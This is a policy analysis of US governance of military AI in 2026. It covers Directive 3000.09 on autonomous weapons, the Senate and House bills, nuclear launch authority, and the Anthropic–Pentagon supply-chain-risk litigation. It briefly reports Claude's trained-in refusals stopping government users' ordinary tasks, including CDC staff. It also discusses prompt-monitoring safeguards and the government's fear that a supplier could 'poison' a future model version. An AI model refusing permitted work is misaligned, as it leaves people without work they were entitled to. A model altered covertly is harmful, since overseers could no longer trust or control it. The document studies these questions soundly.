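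When there is an urgent military need, any of the four reviewing officials may ask the Deputy Secretary to waive the review. The waiver removes the two approvals and the checks that go with them. On a plain reading, it does not remove the testing rules or the separate requirement for a legal review, so even a weapon with a waiver should have a test record and a lawyer's opinion. The directive does not define urgency or limit how long a waiver can last.

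### Appropriate levels of human judgment

The directive's central standard is that designers must leave commanders and operators able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. This requires broad human involvement in how, when, where and why a weapon operates, according to Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, quoted in *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary on the annual National Defense Authorization Act. It does not require a human to approve each shot, although many people think it does.

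Suppose a commander sends twenty armed drones to a strait for six hours to sink any enemy landing craft they find. He exercises his judgment in deciding to send them. He does not have to approve each attack, and nobody has to watch. But the drones must be able to stay within the strait and the six-hour limit, and must break off or ask for instructions if they cannot. Their operators need training on what the drones might mistake for a landing craft, and a clear procedure for switching them off.

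There are good reasons for a flexible standard. A ship's defences may have seconds to stop a missile, and an enemy who jams the radio link would disable every drone that needs permission to fire. But "appropriate" gives an inspector very little to measure. It would help if the reviewing officials wrote down, for each weapon, which decisions a person must make and what that person must know at the time. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 version, said it prohibited no particular weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) called that version an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

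The larger problem for civilian control is that the directive mainly guards against machines that depart from their commanders' intentions. A drone attack on the wrong boat is an unintended engagement, but a drone that follows an unlawful order to attack the boat its commander chose has worked as designed. The directive does require anyone who authorises or operates these weapons to follow the law of war, but the senior officials approve a type of weapon and never see the later orders to use it.

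### Why a directive is a weak limit on the leadership

The same leadership writes the directive, carries out the reviews and grants the waivers. Each reviewing official formally has a veto, but the President can dismiss the under secretaries and the Deputy Secretary and replace the Vice Chairman. A leader who wanted a weapon badly enough could obtain a waiver, change the rule or find officials who would approve it.

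Outsiders can learn little about how the Pentagon reviews autonomous weapons. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through review. In June 2026, DefenseScoop (2026) again described the department as largely unforthcoming. Some secrecy is reasonable, since an enemy would want to know which weapons can operate without a radio link, but it leaves Congress as the only outside body that regularly sees the process.

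Congress has expanded what the department must report to it through three successive defence acts, according to Basumallik and colleagues. Under the 2024 act, the department must brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive and explain why. The 2025 act requires annual reports, until the end of 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons that the department approves and deploys, including any with a waiver. Section 1061 of the 2026 act also requires written notice within 30 days of each waiver. The notice must be unclassified, although it may have a classified annex, and must give the reason for the waiver, a description of the weapon and the expected duration.

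These duties make a hidden waiver unlawful, but they leave gaps. The committees may learn of a waiver a month after it takes effect, when the weapon could already be in use. Basumallik and colleagues point out that section 1061 does not require an update if a waiver runs past its expected end, and they want Congress to add that requirement. A weapon that officials wrongly classify as semi-autonomous needs no waiver, so the committees get no notice of it. If a new directive dropped the senior review, there would be nothing to waive, so the committees would hear about the change once, in the briefing, and receive no more waiver notices.

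A directive has some advantages over a statute. The technology changes quickly, and the department can correct a mistake in weeks, whereas Congress may take years. Elected leaders are also entitled to change military policy, including their predecessors' policy. If an official skips the review, an inspector general can establish that the official broke a written order without deciding what the law of war requires. The directive is therefore a useful check on a careless programme manager or an impatient commander, but a poor check on the Secretary of Defense, who can change it.

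Hegseth's plans for a new command show how much the leadership can do before Congress acts. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a command with "service-like authorities" to speed up the adoption of drones and robots. The department wants legislation for it, and the Senate Armed Services Committee's bill would permit a similar command. But according to a memo of 30 November, described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), the Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not legislate. This may be lawful, since he would be delegating powers he already holds, but it could leave a gap in the review of weapons. The 2023 directive makes the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies responsible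 for submitting weapons for approval. A new command that developed its own weapons would also need the approvals, but nobody in it would be explicitly responsible for requesting them.

### The rewrite due in September 2026

NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. Basumallik and colleagues quote the memorandum's aim of adopting AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth to ask how the department would limit the risks if the new version sped up fielding, compressed testing or reduced commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026).

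No new version appears to have become public by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. The department may be late, or it may have issued a text without releasing it. A member of a defence committee can find out by asking whether the department has given the briefing that the 2024 act requires. Until a text appears, nobody outside the department can compare its wording with that of 2023, but it is already clear which passages matter most:

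| In the 2023 directive | A change that would weaken it |
|---|---|
| Designers must allow appropriate human judgment in every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon | Adding "where practicable", or applying the rule only to some weapons |
| Three officials approve before development and again before fielding | One approval, or one official |
| Exempt defensive weapons need a supervisor and may select only equipment | Dropping the supervisor, or allowing people as targets |
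| Testing rules apply however the department buys the weapon | Letting fast-track purchases skip tests |
| Only the Deputy Secretary can waive the review | Letting commanders grant waivers |

Some changes could be improvements. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions instead of replacing them. An update could cover targeting software, or specify how large a software change must be before a weapon needs a new review.

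### The Senate committee's framework

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence act on 10 June 2026 and approved it by 18 votes to 9, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) traces the provisions on autonomous weapons largely to a bill by Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, whose text the Republican majority accepted. The committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, so its conditions apply to weapons it wants the forces to have.

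The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". It then lists what that involves:

- Human operators must be able to supervise the weapon. The directive requires supervision only as a condition of some exemptions, so this is a substantial addition.
- There must be a way to intervene or terminate. For the drones in the strait, a great deal would depend on whether an automatic shutdown after six hours counts, or whether an operator must be able to reach them at any moment.
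- Fail-safe mechanisms must allow manual control, and operators must receive adequate monitoring data. A stop button is of little use to someone who can't tell that anything is wrong.
- The weapon must keep records of its target selection data and logic. An investigator could use these to find out whether a strike followed from a sensor error or from the instructions that a person gave.
- The weapon must operate in compliance with international law, the rules of engagement, treaties and department policy.

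Of these clauses, the one on records would protect most against misuse by senior commanders, because it could preserve evidence of what a commander set the weapon to look for. It would protect much less if the same commander controlled the records.

The draft would also create an incident repository, a central collection of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This should help the forces learn from accidents, but it would probably miss deliberate abuse, because there is no failure to report when a weapon does what an official wanted.

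The committee would write the existing senior review into law, so that the department could not abolish it by reissuing the directive. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation would have to ensure that weapons work as expected in realistic conditions. The Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. With more work and a third of the money, the office would probably test less thoroughly. Basumallik and colleagues add that the draft does not address the waiver, so it is unclear whether the Deputy Secretary could still grant one.

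The House committee's version is looser. According to Basumallik and colleagues, it would give the department a year to update its policy and require procedures to identify the commanders or operators responsible for authorising, supervising and terminating the use of force. It leaves most other details to the department.

The two chambers still have to agree on one text, and no final 2027 act appears to have been published by early December 2026, so it is too early to know which of these provisions it will keep. The 30 November memo also allows for the possibility that Congress will not pass legislation for the new command. The reporting duties from the 2024, 2025 and 2026 acts apply in the meantime.

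### The Kelly bill and the HALO Act

Two U.S. Senate bills from June 2026 take different approaches to the same problem. Senator Mark Kelly, whom Hegseth had censured, introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), and the committee's draft borrows from it. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), or HALO Act.

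Kelly's bill relies mainly on testing. Before a weapon that can select and engage targets without human supervision could enter service, an independent team would have to try to jam, deceive and manipulate it, and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation would then have to certify it. The director would have to test it again after any significant software update. The bill would also require published testing standards and regular reports to the defence committees. The bill's design rules are weaker. They apply "to the maximum extent practicable", and those on supervision, intervention and manual control apply only "when appropriate given system design". A manufacturer could argue that intervention is not appropriate for a drone built to fly without a radio link.

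Under the HALO Act, the Secretary would have to identify a "designated commander" for each engagement or class of engagements, who would be legally accountable however much the AI contributed. The Act would also write the two existing approvals into statute, with exceptions, and bar the system from expanding its own targets or area without human authorisation. Both bills require records of the human operators' actions as well as the weapon's data and logic, which investigators would need to tell whether a bad order or a faulty machine was to blame.

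Schiff's bill would also bar a drone that loses its communications link from attacking targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. This would be a serious restriction in a war with heavy jamming, where weapons that can keep finding targets without a link are especially valuable. But the rule may be weaker than it looks, because it refers to "general classes or specific types of targets", and an operator might satisfy it by selecting all enemy landing craft in advance.

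The HALO Act is stronger on accountability than Kelly's bill, up to a point. Its designated commander is the highest-ranking commissioned officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon. The President and the Secretary of Defense are civilians, so neither could be the designated commander, even if the unlawful order came from them. Ordinary criminal law would still apply to the Secretary, but the bill's record of responsibility would go no higher than a senior military officer.

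Kelly's bill has a similar gap. It would protect operators from reprisal when they report doubts about a weapon's reliability or controls, but this protection would not cover doubts about whether an order is lawful. Operators with legal doubts would have to use the existing routes to an inspector general or a member of Congress. Covering legal doubts too would take only a few more words and make the bill much more useful against abuse by the leadership.

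### Nuclear launch authority

Only the President can order the use of nuclear weapons, and nobody else has to agree. This rule began as a form of civilian control. After the bombing of Nagasaki in August 1945, Harry Truman forbade the military to drop another atomic bomb without his express permission. Dwight Eisenhower later let some commanders use nuclear weapons in extreme emergencies, but the decision has normally stayed with the President.

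A military aide stays close to the President with a briefcase containing the strike options. The President would normally talk to the defence secretary and senior commanders, but he may ignore their advice or decide without them. He proves his identity with a code, a military command centre sends an encrypted order, and the crews of missiles, submarines or aircraft authenticate it and carry it out. Land-based missiles can launch within minutes, and nobody can call them back. The two-person rule keeps any officer from launching alone, but the crews check only that the order is genuine, and they know almost nothing about the reasons for it.

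Officers may still refuse a manifestly unlawful nuclear order. In 2017 Gen. John Hyten, who led US Strategic Command, said he would tell a president if an order were illegal and propose lawful options. That would help only if the President consulted him. Military lawyers review the standard plans in advance, so an order to carry one out would look lawful to almost everyone who received it, even if the President had no legal basis for starting the war.

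The Senate committee's draft would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The Arms Control Association notes that members of both parties sought such a ban in 2023. The ban is worth having because, without it, a false alarm could lead straight to a launch, with nobody in Petrov's position to doubt the alarm. A statute would also bind later administrations that might want to delegate the decision to a machine.

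But the ban does not limit the President's own authority. It requires that a human make the decision, so he could order a strike in anger, on bad advice or without any lawful reason and still comply. The ban also leaves open two ways AI could make his sole authority more dangerous.

AI could shape what the President sees. If the military uses software to assess whether an attack is under way, rank the options and pick the targets, the President may have only a few minutes to accept or reject the software's conclusions. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a separate bill to ban AI from nuclear targeting, but the committee did not include the ban.

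AI could also replace people between the President and the missiles. If the "decision" in the ban means only the President's, software that relays and carries out his order does not make that decision, so the ban might allow the command centre or the crews to be automated. That would remove the people Schlesinger's and Milley's improvised checks depended on. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review went further than the Senate draft. It committed the United States to keeping a human involved in every action critical to informing or executing the President's nuclear decisions. Congress could put that commitment into law.

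Limiting the President himself would take a different kind of statute. Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, who both supported the AI ban in 2023, have for years proposed a bill that would forbid a president to use nuclear weapons first unless Congress had declared war and authorised the strike. Congress has never passed it, and supporters of the president's sole authority argue that an enemy might exploit any delay, that allies rely on the threat of a rapid American response, and that the limit may conflict with a president's powers as commander-in-chief.

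The need for speed is a strong argument for letting the President decide alone when missiles are already on their way, but a much weaker one when the United States would be the first to use nuclear weapons. A president who has time to plan a first strike usually has time to get a second person's agreement. A narrower law could require another official to confirm only first use, and leave retaliation to the President. If that official were a cabinet member, the President could replace him with someone more willing, so the law would also have to name a successor or require the agreement of someone in Congress.

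### Who can change each rule

| Rule | Author | Who can change it | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Defense Department | The department's leadership, or the President by ordering a change | Defence committees, within 30 days of a change |
| Waiver of the senior review | Deputy Secretary of Defense | The Deputy Secretary | Defence committees, in writing within 30 days |
| Annual reports on autonomous weapons | Congress, in the 2025 act | Congress; the duty ends after 2029 | Defence committees |
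| Senate framework (proposed) | Senate Armed Services Committee | Congress, once enacted | The department's incident repository |
| Kelly bill (proposed) | Senator Kelly | Congress, once enacted | Defence committees; the public, for testing standards |
| HALO Act (proposed) | Senator Schiff | Congress, once enacted | The public, 30 days before a change to the department's AI principles |
| Ban on AI launch decisions (proposed) | Senate Armed Services Committee | Congress, once enacted | Nobody in particular |
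| President's sole nuclear authority | Presidents since Truman, relying on the Constitution | The President; Congress could try, but a president might challenge the law | Nobody outside the chain of command, before a launch |

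## Agreeing terms with the companies that supply the models

Private companies also set some of the limits on military AI, because the Pentagon relies on them for general-purpose models. In 2026 one of them, Anthropic, refused to drop two limits on the use of its Claude models, and the Pentagon labelled the company a risk to national security. Two federal courts have since disagreed about whether the Pentagon acted lawfully. A company that refuses an elected government's demands may be obstructing democratic control, but it may also be the only outsider able to object.

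### How a supplier can limit military use

A supplier can write limits into the contract, train the model to refuse some tasks, add software that monitors or blocks its use, or stop providing it. Much of what is public about how this works in practice comes from Judge Rita Lin's description of the Pentagon's arrangements with Anthropic in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

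A contract term is only a promise by the customer. Anthropic's policy for defence work prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but the company could not enforce it technically or see how the department was using Claude. A commander could still have ordered either, and the contract would not have stopped the software from carrying out the order. Anthropic could have objected only afterwards, if it found out. Such terms mainly influence officials and lawyers who do not want to breach an agreement.

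Training takes effect when someone gives the order. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, such as helping to make biological or nuclear weapons, and that training stays with the model wherever it is used. The model can refuse without anyone at the company knowing about the order. This comes closest to a soldier's refusal, but it can take a commander by surprise, because nobody can list in advance everything a model will decline to do. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic then worked with the government to fix the problem.

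Safeguards are separate programs that run alongside the model. On commercial Claude, they can detect harmful use as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has only a monitor that scores prompts for risk. The monitor cannot block anything, so it does not interfere with the chain of command, and Anthropic cannot read the scores. The scores form a record that could be valuable to an inspector general with the right to read it, but they provide little check if only the unit that wrote the prompts can see them.

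Withdrawing service is the bluntest method, and its effect depends on where the model runs. A company that hosts a model on its own servers can cut off a customer at once, which would stop lawful operations along with unlawful ones. On the Pentagon's systems, however, Anthropic cannot alter the model or shut it down after delivering it, even during a battle. Each new version is a complete replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before use. Anthropic could still refuse to supply the next version.

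### The demand for any lawful use

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under Anthropic's two limits. The Pentagon did not treat the limits as a security problem. One of its agencies gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the department signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's defence policy was already looser than its commercial one and permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

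In autumn 2025 the Defense Department and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". An any-lawful-use clause lets the government use a model for any legal purpose, with no further limits from the supplier. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo requiring such a clause in every department contract for AI services.

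Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which the AI itself picks a target and launches the strike. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the Pentagon mostly practical reasons. He said Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. He also said AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law had not been written to address.

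The second point explains why a promise to stay within the law did not satisfy the company. An agency that lawfully holds records on millions of people has enough human analysts to study only a few of them, but a model could compile a profile of every person. Each step might be legal even if no legislature had considered the result.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and shut it out of federal work. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. It was hard to reconcile calling the company a danger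 with treating it as indispensable.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, though he accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk label. He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and barred every company that did business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

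Anthropic received the formal letter on 4 March. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, had just written a memo calling the company an unacceptable threat to national security. The day the letter arrived, he emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had applied the label under two different statutes, which send legal challenges to different courts. Anthropic sued in both on 9 March.

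| | District court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 27 August 2026, by Judge Lin | 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, from the 2011 defence act | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from a 2018 law on supply chains |
| Risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system | "Any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" an information technology product |
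| Other actions under review | Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors | None |
| Result | Anthropic won on most claims | The Pentagon won |

Lin held that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment. The department had accepted the two limits for two years, and it raised a supply chain risk only after the dispute had reached the press. Michael's memo listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. Lin also held that the government had denied Anthropic due process by acting before the company could respond.

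She then found that the label did not fit the statute, which is aimed at covert sabotage, not a position a supplier states openly in negotiations. The procedure was faulty too. The law required Hegseth to consider less drastic measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but the record contained no sign that he had. Under the department's rules, the risk assessment should have come from its under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating with the company at the time.

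The government's explanation also changed during the case. Michael first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. After Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not do this, government lawyers said the real danger was that the company might "poison" a future version. They conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

Lin struck down the label under the older law and blocked both Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The government had already conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's order. Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers. Nobody disputed the Pentagon's right to choose another supplier, and Lin did not require it to buy anything from Anthropic.

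A month later, in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the label under the 2018 law. He found "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk, because Anthropic trains restrictions into it and those restrictions had stopped government users' tasks more than once. A dispute over Claude's use in an overseas military operation had also left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed. On free speech, he held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulation. The 2018 law lets the Secretary act first in urgent cases and hear the supplier afterwards, and Katsas thought Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026)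 quotes the majority's view that the President and the Secretary must decide "how best to balance the competing risks".

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the law as covering suppliers who might sabotage a product, extract data from it or otherwise manipulate it, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. She said the law's history concerned hostile states, not a contractor that openly enforced its own terms. On her reading, "otherwise manipulate" refers to acts similar to sabotage and theft. The majority's broader reading could cover almost any limit that a supplier builds into a product. Frazier (2026), in Lawfare's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, faults the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements point to a narrower set of threats.

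The courts gave very different weight to the same incidents. Lin found that the dispute over the overseas operation arose from a remark an Anthropic executive had made to another contractor. Nobody at the company tried to stop the operation, and Amodei told the department he had no objection. She also noted that the CDC had been using the commercial version of Claude, not the government one. The appeals court treated such incidents as warnings of what could go wrong in a war.

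That fear is reasonable, since a commander cannot plan around software that may refuse without warning. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. But every large language model is unpredictable to some degree, which is a better reason to test them all than to exclude one company. The majority has a stronger argument in the wording of the statute, because "any person" is broader than "an adversary".

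### How both rulings can stand

The rulings concern separate labels under separate laws, and neither court can overrule the other. Lin's decision removed one label and the wider bans. The other label remains, so the Pentagon may refuse to buy Claude and may forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, though contractors may still use it for other customers. The courts' findings on motive are harder to reconcile, since Lin found that the government was retaliating against speech and the appeals court found that it was enforcing a contract term.

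A higher court may have to settle this. The government had appealed against an earlier injunction from Lin, but the parties agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear its other case. On 20 November Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that they would probably agree, because the court had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing that month.

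Anthropic may lose its defense business even if it wins in court. The Pentagon's chief technology officer said in September that the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic and expected to move the rest within weeks, as Constantin reports. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers advise contractors to consider whether to stop using the company's products altogether. But other agencies have kept working with Anthropic. The National Security Agency was deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, by April, according to news reports that Lin cites. The agency is unlikely to have done so if it expected sabotage from the company.

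The appeals court's ruling could also affect companies that have no dispute with the Pentagon. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, warns that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a supply chain risk. If a supplier can be labeled a risk for refusing a contract term, it has a reason to keep quiet about its doubts or to put its limits where customers won't notice them. The Pentagon would then know less about how the models it uses behave.

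### What other companies accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Under the excerpts it published, the Pentagon could use its models "for all lawful purposes", but the models would not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy required human control. The Pentagon can therefore change OpenAI's limit by rewriting its own policy, which it could not have done with Anthropic's. Within days, after criticism, OpenAI added a term against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. The word "intentional" leaves room for argument about whether the term covers information that an agency collects by accident.

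OpenAI also said it would run the models in the cloud with its own safety software and have security-cleared staff involved. This might restrain the military more than Anthropic's promise on paper, because OpenAI could see or block some misuse. It would also give OpenAI more of the operational control that Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater". He was a competitor who had just lost the Pentagon's business, and outsiders cannot check his judgement without the full contract.

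Google conceded more, according to press reports in April 2026. Its agreement reportedly let the government use its models for any lawful purpose. The agreement also reportedly stated that the models were not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Google reportedly has no right to veto lawful operations, so this statement of intent may be hard to enforce.

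In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* mentions these agreements but not their terms. All eight companies probably accepted some form of a clause allowing any lawful use, because Hegseth's January memo requires it. A reviewer should still read each contract, since contracts that share the clause may differ on who runs the safety software and who can see the records.

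### What NSPM-11 requires

Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026, which replaced a Biden-era memorandum on the same subject, turned much of the Pentagon's position into policy for all the national security agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rests on four pillars:

- **Adoption.** Agencies must remove unnecessary barriers and give their staff the most advanced models without delay.
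- **Adaptation.** They should adapt commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers, or build their own where commercial products are unsuitable.
- **Assurance.** Their AI must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and must operate within the law and government policy.
- **Accountability.** Agencies may not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance, and commanders and agency heads remain responsible for this.

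The memorandum refers to an "unbroken chain of command" running from the democratic process through civilian and military leaders to the people who carry out a mission. It defines a chain of command as a line of properly designated "individuals" who exercise authority and control to achieve "a lawful objective". An order to do something illegal therefore falls outside the definition, and software cannot be a link in the chain because the links must be people. But the memorandum does not name anyone outside the executive to decide whether an objective is lawful, and it creates no rights that a company or a soldier could enforce in court. EPIC, a privacy group, complains in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights.

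Under the assurance pillar, agencies must ensure that no company is able to block, disable or degrade an AI system that the forces depend on, or to materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* points out that a supplier therefore cannot withdraw a deployed model on its own, even over safety concerns. The rule has a sound purpose, since an executive who could switch off a weapon during a battle would hold a power no private citizen should have. It would also stop a company from secretly changing a model to favour someone.

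The rule concerns what a company *could* do, so a promise not to interfere is not enough. Anthropic's arrangement on classified systems already met most of it, but a supplier that runs its own safety software in the cloud might have more trouble meeting it. It is less clear how the rule applies to refusals a company trains into a model before delivery. An official could argue that such refusals prevent use of the system or embed "ideological bias". The supplier could reply that the government had tested and approved the model with the refusals in it. On the supplier's reading, law-following AI would be compatible with the memorandum, provided that somebody had recorded the approval.

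NSPM-11 also tells agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. The instruction extends to subcontractors. The memorandum does not specify how many incidents make a pattern, or whether refusing a contract term counts. Agency heads may grant exceptions for up to a year and must report them to two White House advisers within 30 days. Nobody has to tell Congress about these exceptions, although the Pentagon must tell it when an official waives the review of an autonomous weapon.

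Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, predicts that the four pillars will become contract requirements. Inspectors may therefore learn more from new contracts than from the memorandum, especially because the memorandum also calls for a classified annex.

### Should a company have a say in how a democracy fights?

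Voters can remove a president and Congress can refuse to fund a war, but citizens cannot vote Amodei out. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which backed the government in court, argues that a company cannot embed itself in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". If every supplier set its own limits, the armed forces' options would depend partly on which company had won the contract. A company with good values could also come under new managers or owners, or change its position.

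Vague limits cause trouble even when everyone accepts their purpose. Soldiers should not have to work out during an operation whether a drone has become "fully" autonomous. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time to seek an exception. If he understood them correctly, this would have put a private executive in the chain of command, and the Pentagon was right to object. Nothing stopped a supplier from adding more limits later, either. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer warned at the May hearing of a "very real prospect of new red lines".

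The first argument for the supplier is that companies are free not to sell. If a company declines to make a weapon, the government can still buy one elsewhere, and Hegseth himself said he had other vendors. Suppliers also know things about their products that generals do not. Few people would accuse an engine maker of usurping the President's powers if it refused to certify its engine for a particular aircraft.

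A company may also be the only outsider who learns of a plan early enough to object. "Any lawful use" is a weaker limit than it sounds, because the executive's own lawyers normally decide first what is lawful, as they did with the boat strikes. Courts may take years to reach a different view, or may decline to rule at all. A company can refuse before the operation begins, without having to prove that anyone has broken the law.

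A supplier is, however, a weaker check than either side tends to suggest. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude on classified networks, so it would probably not have known about an abuse. Its refusal also did not keep AI out of autonomous weapons or surveillance, because other companies took over the work on looser terms. The refusal mainly made a disagreement public before the contract was signed, which has some value because legislators cannot regulate a use they have never heard of.

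The most reasonable settlement would leave an elected government free to end a contract whose terms it dislikes, and a company free to refuse new terms without losing its unrelated business. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, observes that the Pentagon invoked a rarely used statute when it could have wound down its relationship with Anthropic through ordinary procurement. Government lawyers replied that ordinary procurement would not deal with Anthropic as a subcontractor, but Lin thought that existing rules appeared to cover this. TechNet's *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026) similarly argues that the government may not use security findings as a pretext in disputes over commercial terms. If a company can lose most of its customers by refusing, very few will refuse any request, even a plainly unlawful one.

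### Letting Congress set the limits

A third option is for the legislature to decide. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* argues that the authority to set limits on AI in national security belongs with Congress, and that the executive should not decide alone what counts as unlawful surveillance. A statute would bind every supplier equally, and voters could punish the legislators who wrote it. It would also make the any-lawful-use clause much less worrying, because if Congress prohibited the mass profiling of Americans, a contract that permitted every lawful use would automatically exclude it.

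This position is the best of the three in principle, but Congress's record in the Anthropic dispute is not encouraging. The 2011 law required Hegseth to tell congressional committees which less drastic measures he had considered. He sent six identical letters that left this out, and by Lin's account Congress did not ask for more. The Senate's proposed rules on autonomous weapons would cover part of what Anthropic wanted, but they had not become law by early December 2026. In Europe, Constantin notes that the European Union's AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, so a European company that refused such a use would have only its contract to rely on.

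Drafting a law would also be hard. A ban on "mass surveillance" means little unless it specifies how many people, what kinds of data and whether it covers records that an agency has bought. Even a well-drafted law would need someone with access to classified systems to check that agencies were obeying it. And a president whose party controls Congress might face no new limits.

A supplier and the Pentagon could agree in their contract to a narrow limit that expires when Congress passes a law on the same subject, whether that law is stricter or looser. Elected representatives would then make the final decision, and the executive could not end the limit simply by waiting. Congress could also specify that if a company refuses a contract term, and there is no evidence of sabotage, the government has a reason to end the contract but not to blacklist the company.

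### Questions to ask about a contract

A legislator or inspector who reviews one of these agreements should ask:

1. **Who decides whether a use is lawful?** If the answer is the agency's own lawyers, their opinions should be in writing and available to the oversight committees.
2. **Do the limits change when policy changes?** A term that refers to "department policy" is only as strong as the current version of that policy.
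3. **What will the model refuse?** The supplier should disclose the refusals that it has deliberately trained in, and the government should test them in the exact version it will use. It should also record which ones it has approved.
4. **Who can read the prompts, logs and risk scores?** At least one reader should be outside the unit that uses the model.
5. **Who can change the model or its safety settings?** The contract should require a named official's approval and a new round of tests. This applies to changes that the government requests as well as to the supplier's own.
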